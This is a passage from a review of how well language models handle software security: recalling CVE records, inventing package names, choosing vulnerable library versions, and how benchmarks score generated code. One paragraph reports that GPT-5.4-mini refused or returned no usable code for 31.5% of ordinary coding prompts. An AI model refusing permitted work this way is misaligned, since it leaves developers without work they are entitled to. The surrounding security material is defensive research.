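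The test was also hard to pass. The NVD's description of CVE-2024-5756 doesn't contain the CVE number. If the other descriptions don't either, a model could detect the mismatch only by recalling which vulnerability the number referred to, which was impossible for vulnerabilities published after its training cutoff. A real advisory page normally shows the number, so a model could compare it with the one in the question.

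Still, a search can easily return the wrong record. When the same researchers used ChatGPT's web search, it often found vulnerabilities with the right final digits but the wrong year. For example, a question about the non-existent CVE-2027-30066 could bring up a real vulnerability numbered 30066 from another year. A model with search can therefore make a mistake similar to ChatGPT's earlier one with invented numbers, but with a genuine source attached to the answer.

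Supplying a model with the right text helps, but more text is not always better. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) examined rules that models wrote for detecting network attacks, and counted network addresses and CVE references that had no basis in the material supplied. These errors were negligible when the prompt contained CVE descriptions, but much more common when it also included examples of working attacks. The count covers only errors that are easy to spot, and the paper leaves subtler ones to human experts.

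### Invented details and changing records

Models also add details even when they are given the right documents. In *Domain-constrained Synthesis of Inconsistent Key Aspects in Textual Vulnerability Descriptions*, Han, Pan and colleagues (2025) had models merge the descriptions of 100 vulnerabilities from four databases. Each merged description had to cover five points: the type of vulnerability, its root cause, how an attack works, who could carry it out and what harm it would do. A point counted as wrong if it contained any fabricated information.

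With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 fabricated something in 9% of its statements about the attacker and 18% of those about the root cause. ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, had rates between 17% and 25%. If GPT-4's errors on the five points were independent, about half of its descriptions would contain at least one, but the true share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster in difficult cases. Guiding the models with templates and technical terms cut GPT-4's rates to between 5% and 10%. These models are now old, but the root cause is likely to remain one of the harder points because the databases often omit it.

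Han and colleagues found that the root cause was missing from 49% to 66% of descriptions, depending on the database. When they combined all four databases, it was still missing from 23%. The databases' descriptions of the root cause also differed in 38% of cases, and their descriptions of the vulnerability type differed in 67%. Many of these differences are in the level of detail. For instance, one database's record includes only that a program mishandles a certain processor instruction, while another's adds that this happens only on certain processors. A grader who uses the first record as an answer key might mark the extra detail as invented.

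A correct answer can also come with a wrong explanation. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, found that 30.3% of models' correct verdicts on whether code was vulnerable came with fabricated or causally wrong reasoning. A test that scores only the verdict would give these answers full marks, but a developer who relied on the explanation could repair the wrong part of the program.

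Vulnerability records also change after publication. *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 of the over 200,000 vulnerabilities discovered in the past decade have had their records changed or updated. A model may have learned the original record, the revised one or both. To study this, the team asked models about changes made during 2024 to the records of 1,060 older vulnerabilities rated high in severity.

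Five models answering without documents scored 0.29 to 0.36 out of 1 for correctness but 0.78 to 0.80 for similarity to the right answers, so here too a wrong answer looked much like a right one. The question was difficult because the models had to explain how the current record differs from an earlier one, which requires knowing both.

Simple retrieval didn't help GPT-4o-mini, which scored 0.32 from memory and 0.28 with a basic search system that found almost none of the relevant information. Neighbouring CVE numbers often belong to similar vulnerabilities, so a search by meaning easily returns the wrong one. Zhou and colleagues kept each vulnerability's text together and gave matching keywords three times the weight of similar meaning. With these and other changes to the search, the model scored 0.83.

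Two smaller models trained to prefer the updated records scored 0.24 and 0.26 without retrieval, and 0.83 and 0.88 with the improved search. Most of the gain thus came from finding the right record, and a better model wouldn't necessarily have found it.

### Log4Shell and later incidents

Log4Shell shows how quickly correct advice can become wrong. In December 2021, the Apache Software Foundation announced a vulnerability in Log4j, a very widely used Java library for keeping logs. An attacker who could get a certain kind of text into a log could make the program fetch and run hostile code (CVE-2021-44228). Apache told users to upgrade to version 2.15.0, but the recommended version changed three more times in under three weeks. For users of Java 8 or later, the sequence was:

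| Recommended version | Why Apache replaced it |
|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | The repair was incomplete in some configurations (CVE-2021-45046) |
| 2.16.0 | Crafted input could crash the program (CVE-2021-45105) |
| 2.17.0 | An attacker who could change the logging configuration could run code (CVE-2021-44832) |
| 2.17.1 | None of these three flaws remained |

Version 2.15.0 would have been the correct answer in a key written the first weekend, but a wrong one in a key written the following week. Apache first described CVE-2021-45046 as a way to crash a program and gave it a low severity score, then raised the score to critical after researchers found that it could let attackers run code. Apache also withdrew an early workaround, a setting that turned off the dangerous feature in some older versions, because it didn't block every attack.

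All current models have cutoffs long after these events, so their training data probably includes all four recommendations. It also includes many uncorrected news reports and blog posts that recommended 2.15.0 or the workaround. A model has to work out which advice came last, which is hard when pages are undated. Retrieval can fail in the same way if the search returns an article from the first few days instead of Apache's current notice.

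In later incidents, "upgrade to the latest version" could be bad advice. In March 2024, a developer discovered a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of xz Utils, a set of compression tools. These were the newest versions, so the remedy was to go back to an older one. In 2025, worms that spread through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, stole passwords and access keys. Developers had to replace any credentials the worms might have stolen, as well as remove the infected package. React2Shell, a vulnerability announced in December 2025 in the web framework React, was more like Log4Shell, because further flaws made more updates necessary within days.

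The studies described so far reveal little about how models handle such incidents. Abdullah et al. and Fayyazi et al. drew large samples of vulnerabilities and didn't track how the advice on any one of them changed. Fayyazi et al.'s sample does include CVE-2025-30066, a March 2025 incident in which attackers altered a popular component for automating work on GitHub so that it exposed users' secrets. When a model was given the NVD description, the researchers credited 61% of its answer to that description, 26% to the model's own knowledge and 13% to the question. These figures don't show whether the answer was right, or whether it would have told a developer to replace the exposed secrets.

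### Packages that do not exist

Developers also rely on models to decide what to install. Most programs use packages, ready-made pieces of software that a single command downloads from a public registry such as npm or, for Python, PyPI. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Normally the installation fails, but anyone can register an unused name. In an attack known as slopsquatting, an attacker notices that models keep inventing the same name and publishes a malicious package under it.

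Spracklen and colleagues carried out the best-known measurement of how often models recommend packages that don't exist, using 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and 576,000 code samples. Overall, 19.7% of the recommended packages didn't exist, according to *PackMonitor* (2026). The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for openly available ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

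*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test in April 2026 with the same prompts, half for Python and half for JavaScript. The models invented between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at 4.09%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 were both at about 4.8%. The best result is no better than GPT-4 Turbo's two years earlier. The main change is that DeepSeek V3.2, which is openly available, did about as well as the commercial models.

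Not all open models have caught up. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in four programming languages. A very small DeepSeek model, with 1.3 billion parameters, invented 39.2% of its packages. A version with 6.7 billion parameters invented 12.6% in Python but 44.8% in Rust. Developers who run a small model on their own computer, or use a less common language, may therefore face a much higher risk than Churilov found.

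Checking whether a package exists is difficult because the name used in code can differ from the name in the registry. Python code that uses the package `scikit-learn`, for example, imports it with `import sklearn`. A program that searches the registry for every imported name may therefore count some correct imports as invented packages. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper made this mistake and also relied on old lists of packages. After he corrected both and checked the names against the live registries in November 2026, every model's measured rate of invented packages fell by about a fifth.

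The ranking also depends on whether the unit counted is a package or an answer. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented packages but the lowest share of answers containing one, at 2.15%. It refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and an answer without code can't name a package. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates look too low.

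The five models had 104 invented package names in common. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models at once, although the registries block some of the names. The models may have learned the same mistakes from the same web pages, or extended a naming pattern too far. For instance, the JavaScript framework Ember has modules whose names look like those of separate packages, but they come only as part of its main package.

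Only 25 of the 2,282 invented names were registered as real packages within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, but Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and researchers may have registered some to keep attackers from using the names. The models also recommended at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware. An unfamiliar package name in a model's answer is therefore worth checking before installation, even though most invented names would only produce an error message.

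### Real packages with known vulnerabilities

A model can recommend a real package but choose a vulnerable version. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models for this on 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow. One prompt asked the models to write the version number in a comment beside each imported library, and another asked for a separate file listing the required libraries. The researchers then looked up every version in a database of known vulnerabilities.

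With the first prompt, the share of tasks involving at least one library version with a known vulnerability ranged from 36.7% for Qwen3-30B to 55.7% for Kimi-K2.5. It was 46.2% for GPT-5.4, 50.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the vulnerable versions had a flaw rated high or critical.

These rates overstate how often the models themselves chose vulnerable versions. When a model gave no version, Wang and colleagues assumed the latest release as of February 2026, and some of those releases had known vulnerabilities. The vulnerable version they counted most often was 6.0.1 of the web framework Django, with 400 cases across all ten models. Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after the cutoffs of nine of the models, so nearly all of those cases must come from the researchers' assumption.

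The second prompt helps separate the two effects. With that prompt, GPT-5.4 gave a version for only 6.45% of the libraries, so nearly all the rest counted as the latest release, and 28.1% of tasks still involved a known vulnerability. With the first prompt, it gave versions for 95.18% of the libraries, and 46.2% of tasks did. GPT-5.4's own version choices therefore seem to add about 18 percentage points.

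The choice of tasks also raises the rates, because the study included only libraries with at least one known vulnerability in their history. A vulnerable library doesn't always make a program vulnerable, since the program may never use the faulty part. Wang and colleagues matched version numbers with records and didn't test whether an attack would work.

The models chose versions that were old even compared with their training data. The typical version came out 9 to 31 months before the model's cutoff. Qwen3.5-397B had the latest cutoff, January 2026, but half of the versions it gave dated from June 2023 or earlier. Requests, a popular library for fetching web pages, has more than 50 releases, but three-quarters of the version numbers given for it were 2.31.0. This is probably because a version that was current for a long time appears in far more tutorials and project files than its safer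 successor. Models may favour outdated Log4j advice for the same reason.

Depending on the model, 72% to 91% of the vulnerabilities had been public before its knowledge cutoff, so the models could in principle have learned about most of them. When Wang and colleagues told the models to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities, the share of affected tasks fell by at most 2.2 percentage points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose from 50.5% to 54.8%.

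General requests for secure code had a much larger effect in the study of leading models described earlier, but those models mostly had to apply rules they already knew. Choosing a safe version of a library requires a specific fact about one release, which the model may not remember or connect with the code it is writing. For this reason too, a model that gives sound general advice, such as "keep your libraries up to date", can write a program that doesn't follow it.

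It worked better to list a suitable version of each library in the prompt, free of known vulnerabilities where possible. The share of affected tasks then fell to between 10.9% and 27.6%. It didn't reach zero, partly because about 9% of the libraries had no suitable version without known vulnerabilities and partly because the models added libraries that weren't on the list.

The list also made programs from nine of the ten models more likely to run. On a separate set of 724 tasks with functional tests, those nine had each passed fewer than 20% without it, mostly because the versions they chose wouldn't install together or were too old for the version of Python in use. With the list, they passed between 32% and 52%. The tenth model, GPT-5.4, did slightly worse with the list, passing 46.7% compared with 48.6% without it.

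Developers can't always solve the problem with a small update either. For 95% of the vulnerable versions, every release with the same major version number also had a known vulnerability. Moving from version 2 to version 3 of a library often means changing the code that uses it, so even a correct recommendation to upgrade may leave the developer with a lot of work.

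## How tests decide whether a generated program is secure

A program that a model has just written has no CVE number or advisory, so researchers can't look it up in a database of known vulnerabilities as they can with a library version. They have to examine the program itself, which they do in four main ways.

| Method | What goes in | What counts as a failure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
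| Static analysis | Source code | The code matches a rule for an insecure pattern | Flaws that no rule describes |
| Security test | The running program | An attack succeeds | Attacks that nobody wrote |
| Formal verification | Source code and a list of properties | Some input breaks a property | Flaws outside the listed properties |
| Model as judge | Source code, sometimes with other evidence | The model reports a vulnerability | Whatever the model overlooks or misreads |

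### Static analysis

A static analysis program checks code against a set of rules. To apply a rule for SQL injection, for example, it looks for ways a user's input can reach the text of a query. Because the code doesn't have to run, researchers can check thousands of samples with little effort. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) lists nine studies of secure code generation published in leading software engineering journals and conferences in 2025. Eight used static analysis, and four included no human inspection.

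An early study showed that automated scanners can miss many weaknesses in generated code. Siddiq and Santos (2022), in *SecurityEval Dataset*, had GitHub Copilot complete 130 unfinished Python programs covering 75 CWEs, then checked each one for the weakness its prompt was meant to provoke. CodeQL found that weakness in 24 programs (18.46%), and Bandit, a scanner for Python, found it in 14 (10.77%). Siddiq and Santos also read the code themselves and found it in 96 (73.84%).

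These figures are too old to describe today's Copilot, but they show that a study using only CodeQL would have reported about a quarter of the true rate. One likely reason is that CodeQL had no rule for many of the 75 weaknesses. An alarm also counted only if its CWE number matched the prompt's.

Firouzi and Ghafari compared reviewers' judgments with CodeQL's results on 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. The reviewers only had to decide whether one named weakness was present, and they agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.94. They judged 61% of the programs secure. CodeQL passed 80% because it found only about a third of the vulnerable programs.

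Semgrep, another scanner, passed 60% of the programs, which is close to the correct share because its errors nearly cancelled out. It missed about 190 vulnerable programs and flagged about 210 secure ones. A scanner can therefore estimate a model's average well and still be unreliable for individual programs. When only the alarms raised by both scanners were counted, 76% were correct, but 70% of the vulnerable programs went undetected.

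Scanners also disagree. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) ran three scanners on programs written by a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with extra training in secure coding. CodeQL passed 99% of the programs, Bandit 75% and Bearer 65%.

It isn't always obvious which scanner is right. Dai and colleagues describe a program that runs a backup script chosen by the user without checking it for harmful commands. CodeQL passed the program, but they count this as command injection. The task was to run the script provided, so whether this is a flaw depends on who is allowed to provide the script, which neither the code nor the task specifies.

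### Attacks on the running program

A security test avoids some of this argument by attacking the program and observing what happens. *CWEval* (2025) collects such tests for single functions, and Santos de Moura and colleagues took their 119 tasks from it. The tasks cover 31 CWEs in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task has a functional test and a security test, with separate results. To test for log injection (CWE-117), in which an attacker forges log entries, a tester can send a message containing a line break and check that the log doesn't gain an extra entry.

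Each task comes with a secure and an insecure reference solution, which are used to check the tests. If the insecure solution passed the security test, the test would be missing the flaw. If the secure solution failed either test, the test would be wrong or the task impossible.

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to the part of a web application that runs on the server. The model has to write the whole server program for each of 28 small applications, such as a forum and a calculator, in each of 14 programming frameworks across six languages, which makes 392 tasks. The functional tests and most of the attacks communicate with the program over the web, as a user would, so the same tests work in every language. Other attacks inspect its files and database afterwards, for example to find passwords stored without protection.

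Security experts wrote the attacks. They started with ones they expected to work, then read programs written by GPT-4o and by people to find more. They also ran a static analysis tool for further ideas, which is a good use for such a tool because an expert can discard its false alarms.

A calculator program can work and still be dangerous. The shortest way to write one is to pass the user's text to a function such as Python's `eval`, which runs text as code. This handles ordinary arithmetic, but it will also run a command sent by an attacker. Checking the text first takes more code. The secure calculators were 15.1% longer than the exploitable ones, compared with an average difference of 5.9% across all the tasks.

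Vero and colleagues tested 11 models. OpenAI's o1 wrote working programs for the most tasks (60%), but o3-mini had the highest rate of programs that both worked and withstood the attacks (35%). The attacks succeeded on about half of the working programs.

A program that survives these attacks may still be vulnerable to others, so Vero and colleagues treat their security scores as an upper bound. The true figure may be much lower. In *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (2026), von Arx, Mündler and colleagues had GPT-5 write new tests and attacks for the same 28 applications, and the number of working programs marked insecure more than doubled. But out of 2,227 working programs, the new attacks missed 164 that the original attacks had caught, mostly because they didn't look for passwords stored as plain text.

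A successful attack doesn't always prove a vulnerability, either. In both sets, attacks meant to exhaust a server's resources often gave spurious results, because the task hadn't specified how much data the program had to handle. The researchers left these attacks out of their main results. They also found two faulty functional tests in BaxBench, and Santos de Moura and colleagues made three small corrections to CWEval's tests.

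### Formal verification

A security test tries a few inputs, while formal verification uses mathematics to check a property for every input, or for every input up to some limit. The property might be that a program never writes outside the memory reserved for it. If the property can fail, the verifier produces a counterexample that shows how the program reaches the error.

*How secure is AI-generated Code* (Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a C program by GPT-4 that adds two numbers and can overflow. An ordinary integer in C usually can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so adding 1 to that number gives −2,147,483,648. A functional test with small numbers wouldn't reveal the problem. For a similar program in *The FormAI Dataset* (2023), the verifier reports the line of the addition and the property it violates, "arithmetic overflow on add".

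Tihanyi and colleagues collected 331,000 C programs written by nine language models and checked them with a verifier called ESBMC. By this measure, at least 62.07% of the programs contained a vulnerability, with only minor differences between the models. An earlier study found vulnerabilities in 51.24% of 112,000 programs written by GPT-3.5. However, it checked each program only up to a fixed depth, so it may have missed errors that occur later, such as after many repetitions of a loop.

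The verifier reports integer overflows whether or not an attacker could exploit them, so the 62% isn't the share of programs an attacker could break into. If someone adds two huge numbers on their own computer, an overflow just gives them a wrong answer. The same overflow can be serious in a program that uses the result to decide how much memory to reserve.

These studies also checked only a few properties. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work with the verifier, lists memory safety, arithmetic overflow and assertions, which are conditions written into the code. A website could pass all of these checks and still show one customer's records to another. Verification can also run out of time. *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification* (2024) gave ESBMC 300 seconds for each program, and a fairly large share of the checks ended without a verdict.

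### A model as judge

A language model can read code in any common language and may notice flaws that no rule describes. Its main disadvantage is false alarms. Dai and colleagues judged a small sample of programs themselves and compared their verdicts with those of two model judges and three scanners.

| Judge | Vulnerable programs found (of 21) | Secure programs wrongly flagged (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
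| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 21 |

Llama classified every program as vulnerable, so it found all the flaws but did not distinguish vulnerable programs from secure ones. Qwen was almost as indiscriminate, and once flagged a program for leaking secrets through its log when the program had no log. Both models date from 2024, and stronger ones probably do better.

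Model judges can also be too strict about functionality. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), five models rejected a lot of correct code, and more elaborate instructions made this worse. But *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that judges were more likely to overrate code by models than code by people. A judge with this bias would be a poor choice for deciding whether models write safer code than people do. When the judges approved faulty code, the most common reason (37% of cases) was that they overlooked a bug, such as the omission of a check that the task explicitly requested.

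As with written answers, judges do much better when they have something specific to check than when they must decide from the code alone. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a model judged whether inputs proposed by AI agents triggered a vulnerability. Of the inputs it accepted, 99.1% were valid, and it accepted 97.2% of the valid ones. The judge in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* compared reported flaws with known vulnerabilities and wrongly accepted only one flaw in the whole evaluation.

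### Why the same program also has to work

A test that scores only security will give full marks to useless code, because a program that does nothing resists every attack. An empty login function, for example, has no query for an attacker to change.

For years, many researchers measured security on one set of tasks and functionality on another, because the security tasks often came without functional tests and the general programming tasks were too simple to involve security. Dai and colleagues re-examined four techniques for making models write safer code, scoring both security and functionality on the same programs. SVEN and SafeCoder retrain the model on secure and vulnerable examples. CodeGuard+ steers the model's choice of tokens as it writes, and PromSec revises the prompt repeatedly until a scanner finds nothing wrong.

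PromSec's effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo shows how misleading separate scores can be. On 1,140 Python tasks, the share of programs that Bandit passed rose from 75% to 85%. But the share that passed all their functional tests fell from 51% to 32%, and the joint pass rate fell from 32% to 24%. (For the joint rate, a program also had to satisfy all three scanners.)

The researchers then read the programs by a DeepSeek model that had worked but been insecure, and that a technique had made secure but useless. The vulnerable code was gone from three-quarters of the 69 programs SVEN had affected this way, and from 92% of the 63 PromSec had. Some of the other programs had nothing to do with the task, and a few outputs were junk, such as the word "task" repeated. On average, the techniques also broke 42% of the programs that had been both working and secure.

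CodeGuard+ did raise the joint pass rate for two models, although it had the advantage of being told which weaknesses to avoid. The models were also small or old, and the security scores came from scanners. *CWEval*, which tests code with attacks instead of scanners, also found that a model retrained with SafeCoder wrote much less code that was both functional and secure than the original model did.

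Prompts can involve a similar trade-off. When Vero and colleagues' prompts listed the specific weaknesses to avoid, the joint pass rate rose for every model they tested, but the models generally wrote fewer working programs.

Dai and colleagues consider the joint pass rate too strict, because a program that fails one functional test may need only a small correction. Their alternative, called SAFE, gives no credit to a program with a detected vulnerability. Any other program gets

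$$\frac{e^{x}-1}{e-1}$$

where x is the share of functional tests that it passes. A secure program that passes half of its tests gets about 0.38, so the formula rewards partial success but gives it less than proportional credit.

### How the scores work

The most common scores extend the pass@k formula for exam questions. Suppose a model writes n programs for each of T tasks. For task i, p<sub>i</sub> programs pass the functional test and b<sub>i</sub> pass both tests. Then

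$$\text{func@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-p_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

$$\text{func-sec@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-b_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

Two measures can be used when a model generates k programs for each task. The first is the probability that at least one of the k programs works, averaged over the tasks. The second is the probability that at least one both works and is secure, which at k = 1 is the joint pass rate. Vero and colleagues call these pass@k and sec_pass@k.

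Two further scores describe how often working code is insecure. The functionality-security gap is

$$\Delta_{\text{sec}}(k) = \text{func@}k - \text{func-sec@}k$$

and the conditional vulnerability rate is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{p-b}{p}$$

where p and b are the totals of p<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> over a group of tasks, such as all those in one language.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs for one task. Of these, 80 pass the functional test, and 50 of the 80 also pass the security test. Func@1 is 0.80 and func-sec@1 is 0.50. The gap of 0.30 is the chance that a program picked at random works but is insecure. The conditional vulnerability rate is 30/80, or 0.375, which is the chance of picking an insecure program after discarding the ones that don't work.

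The two scores can rank models differently. If a second model writes 40 working programs out of 100 and 20 of them are secure, its gap is 0.20, but half of its working programs are insecure. Its gap is smaller mainly because it writes so little working code. The conditional rate is unreliable when few programs work and undefined when none do.

The choice of k matters even more. Suppose a model writes 10 programs, of which eight work and two are also secure. At k = 1, func-sec@k is 0.20. At k = 5, it is

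$$1-\frac{\binom{8}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}} = 1-\frac{56}{252} \approx 0.78$$

Func@k meanwhile rises from 0.80 to 1, because only two of the ten programs don't work, so any five include at least one that does. The gap therefore shrinks from 0.60 to 0.22, although the programs are the same.

Santos de Moura and colleagues report results for k = 1, which represents the single program a developer usually accepts, and k = 50, which measures whether the model can produce a secure solution at all. The k = 50 result is useful mainly to a company that can generate many programs and test them all with attacks before choosing one.

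### What the tests cover

CWEval covers 31 CWEs and BaxBench covers 13, out of more than 900 on MITRE's list. Nine of BaxBench's are among the 25 that MITRE ranked as most dangerous in 2024, so the selection isn't random. Several of CWEval's CWEs have only one or two tasks, so a poor result on one of them may be due to a peculiarity of a single task. Each CWEval task checks for only one weakness, so a program that passes may contain another. BaxBench checks each application for an average of 3.3 weaknesses and never more than five.

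Tests of generated code rely heavily on Python, which was the only language in six of the nine studies that Firouzi and Ghafari list. Studies of how well models detect vulnerabilities mostly use C and C++, so a finding that models detect a flaw in C is weak evidence that they avoid it when writing Python.

Test designers also have reason to prefer tasks with one clear solution. *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024) left out five tasks that had several substantially different secure solutions, because it was unclear which should serve as the reference. Leaving them out makes the results easier to interpret, but developers often have to choose between such solutions. CWEval and BaxBench also don't test whether a model can keep a large application secure, because CWEval's tasks are single functions and BaxBench's applications accept only about two kinds of request on average.

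### Leaked and newly generated tasks

Public coding tasks can end up in training data. CWEval is older than most of the models Santos de Moura and colleagues tested with it, so some of the improvement in newer models may come from having seen the tasks. But leaked tasks can't easily explain the weaknesses newer models still have. Failing a task whose solution the model may have seen is, if anything, stronger evidence of a problem.

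One response is to keep making new tasks. AutoBaxBuilder, the system by von Arx and colleagues that produced the stricter attacks on BaxBench, can also create complete tasks in three steps:

1. GPT-5 invents a web application and writes its specification, and four models write programs for it.
2. GPT-5 writes functional tests and revises the tests or the programs until at least one program passes everything.
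3. GPT-5 looks for possible vulnerabilities and writes an attack for each. It then either repairs a vulnerable program or puts the vulnerability into a secure one, without seeing the attack. The system keeps the attack only if it succeeds on the vulnerable version and fails on the secure one.

The third step serves the same purpose as CWEval's pairs of reference solutions, but doesn't require a person to write solutions. Producing a new application takes about two hours and costs less than $4. Checking it takes a person about 15 minutes, compared with three hours to build one by hand. The researchers published 40 new applications, which may also leak into training data, but replacing them would be cheap.

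Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model from 2025, did best on the new applications. It wrote working programs for 83% of the tasks, about the same as its 81% on BaxBench, but only 36% of its programs both worked and passed the security tests, compared with 60% on BaxBench. About 57% of its working programs therefore failed the security tests, compared with 26% on BaxBench. More thorough attacks are a likelier explanation than memorization of BaxBench's tasks, which should have made the share of working programs fall on the new tasks too. The new applications may also offer more opportunities for mistakes.

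A model that helps write a test might have an advantage on it. To check this, the researchers built another 40 applications with different models. The tested models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets, with a correlation above 0.9, and no model did systematically better on tasks it had helped create.

However, this comparison would not reveal a kind of flaw that many models overlook. GPT-5's attacks on BaxBench rarely checked for passwords stored as plain text, so a model whose code stored them that way could have passed. People also find thoroughness hard to judge, and experts who reviewed a sample of the attacks often disagreed about whether the attacks covered enough.

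## Results by vulnerability type, programming language and model version

Most of the tests described so far cover the models available at one time, so they can't show whether newer models write safer code. Two groups have each given the same tasks to successive models. Santos de Moura and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum used the attacks from *CWEval* and found clear but uneven progress. Veracode, which sells security scanners, used static analysis and reported almost no progress until October 2026.

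### Seven model families

Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven families, taking three successive flagship models from each family, plus smaller or cheaper versions where these existed. The Google and OpenAI families are available only as a service. The other five are open models that anyone can download: Qwen (from Alibaba), DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax. Every model wrote 100 programs for each of the 119 tasks, 380,800 in all.

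In every family, the newest flagship wrote more programs that both worked and were secure than the first flagship did. But no family closed the functionality-security gap, the share of programs that work but fail the security test. With one attempt per task, the newest flagships' gaps ranged from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how much each family's gap changed between its first and newest flagship.

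| Family | First and newest flagship | Change with one attempt | Change with 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.175 | −0.148 |
| DeepSeek | V3, V4 Pro | −0.094 | −0.160 |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M3 | −0.056 | −0.085 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | −0.050 | Not significant |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | −0.046 | −0.077 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code | −0.037 | Not significant |
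| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not significant | −0.107 |

These changes don't show which company is improving fastest, because the periods differ. OpenAI's three flagships span 26 months and MiniMax's less than six.

The gap between the share of programs that work and the share that are also secure can stay the same even when a model improves. With one attempt, the gap was almost the same for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%. About 45% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's working programs were insecure, compared with about 30% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so a developer who discards programs that don't work is considerably safer with the newer model.

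Progress wasn't steady either. GPT-5, OpenAI's middle flagship, had a gap of about 0.10, slightly narrower than its successor's. When models had 50 attempts at each task, the gaps for Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot widened at the middle version and then narrowed. On some tasks, those middle versions wrote working programs but no secure ones in 50 attempts.

Some of the improvement may come from reasoning, the intermediate text that many newer models produce before they answer. The first Google and OpenAI models in the study didn't reason, and the later ones did. Reasoning can't be the only cause, however, because none of the three DeepSeek flagships reasoned and their gap still narrowed.

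In 13 of 22 comparisons between a cheaper model and a flagship, the two models' gaps did not differ significantly. In eight of the other nine, the cheaper model's gap was wider. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, wrote nearly as many working programs as V4 Pro but fewer secure ones, which a developer who ran only functional tests wouldn't notice. In the ninth, Gemini 3.7 Flash had a narrower gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro when each had one attempt, but Flash came out six months later, which may explain its advantage.

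### The missing line-break check

The averages combine weaknesses on which the models behave very differently.

| Weakness | What an attacker can do | Results for working programs |
|---|---|---|
| Log injection (CWE-117) | Forge log entries | Almost always insecure, in every family |
| HTTP response splitting (CWE-113) | Add to or replace a website's reply | Almost always insecure, except for some OpenAI models |
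| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | Run a script in another user's browser | Solved by OpenAI's flagship, no progress in Qwen |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | Reach files outside the intended folder | Much better in the OpenAI and DeepSeek flagships, at least half insecure in the other newest models |
| Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) | Make a server contact an address of the attacker's choice | Better in every family |
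| Resource exhaustion (CWE-400) | Keep a server too busy to respond | Worse in the Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek flagships |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | Read memory that the program should not reveal | Worse in OpenAI's newest models |
| Integer overflow (CWE-190) | Make a calculation give a wrong result | Worse in Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Log injection is easy to prevent, because a program only has to remove or convert the line breaks that an attacker uses to forge entries. Santos de Moura and colleagues read samples from different families and found the same omission in all of them. The Python programs copied the message into the log unchanged, as in the first version here:

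```python
# Unsafe: a line break in msg starts a new log entry
log.write(f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}\n")

# Safe: line breaks become visible characters
clean = msg.replace("\r", "\\r").replace("\n", "\\n")
log.write(f"[{timestamp}] Received: {clean}\n")
```

HTTP response splitting comes from the same omission. A web server's reply begins with headers, lines that describe the content that follows. A line break ends a header, and a blank line ends the list of headers, so someone who can put line breaks into a header can add more headers or write the page. The models' programs checked the header's type but did not remove line breaks.

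GPT-5 removed the weaknesses in more than half of its working programs, though GPT-5.6 Sol lost part of that gain. The researchers conclude that the models can write the secure version, since it needs only one more step. They recommend adding examples of both weaknesses to the models' training data.

### Weaknesses that divide the families

To prevent cross-site scripting, a program must escape text from users, which means converting characters such as `<` so that a browser displays them instead of treating them as code. OpenAI's flagship model now does this in every working program it writes for these tasks. Models from Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax also improved greatly, but Qwen's programs were still always insecure, and Moonshot's got worse.

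To prevent path traversal, a program that accepts file names from users has to check that the resulting path stays inside the permitted folder. Among the newest models, only GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro omitted this check less than half the time.

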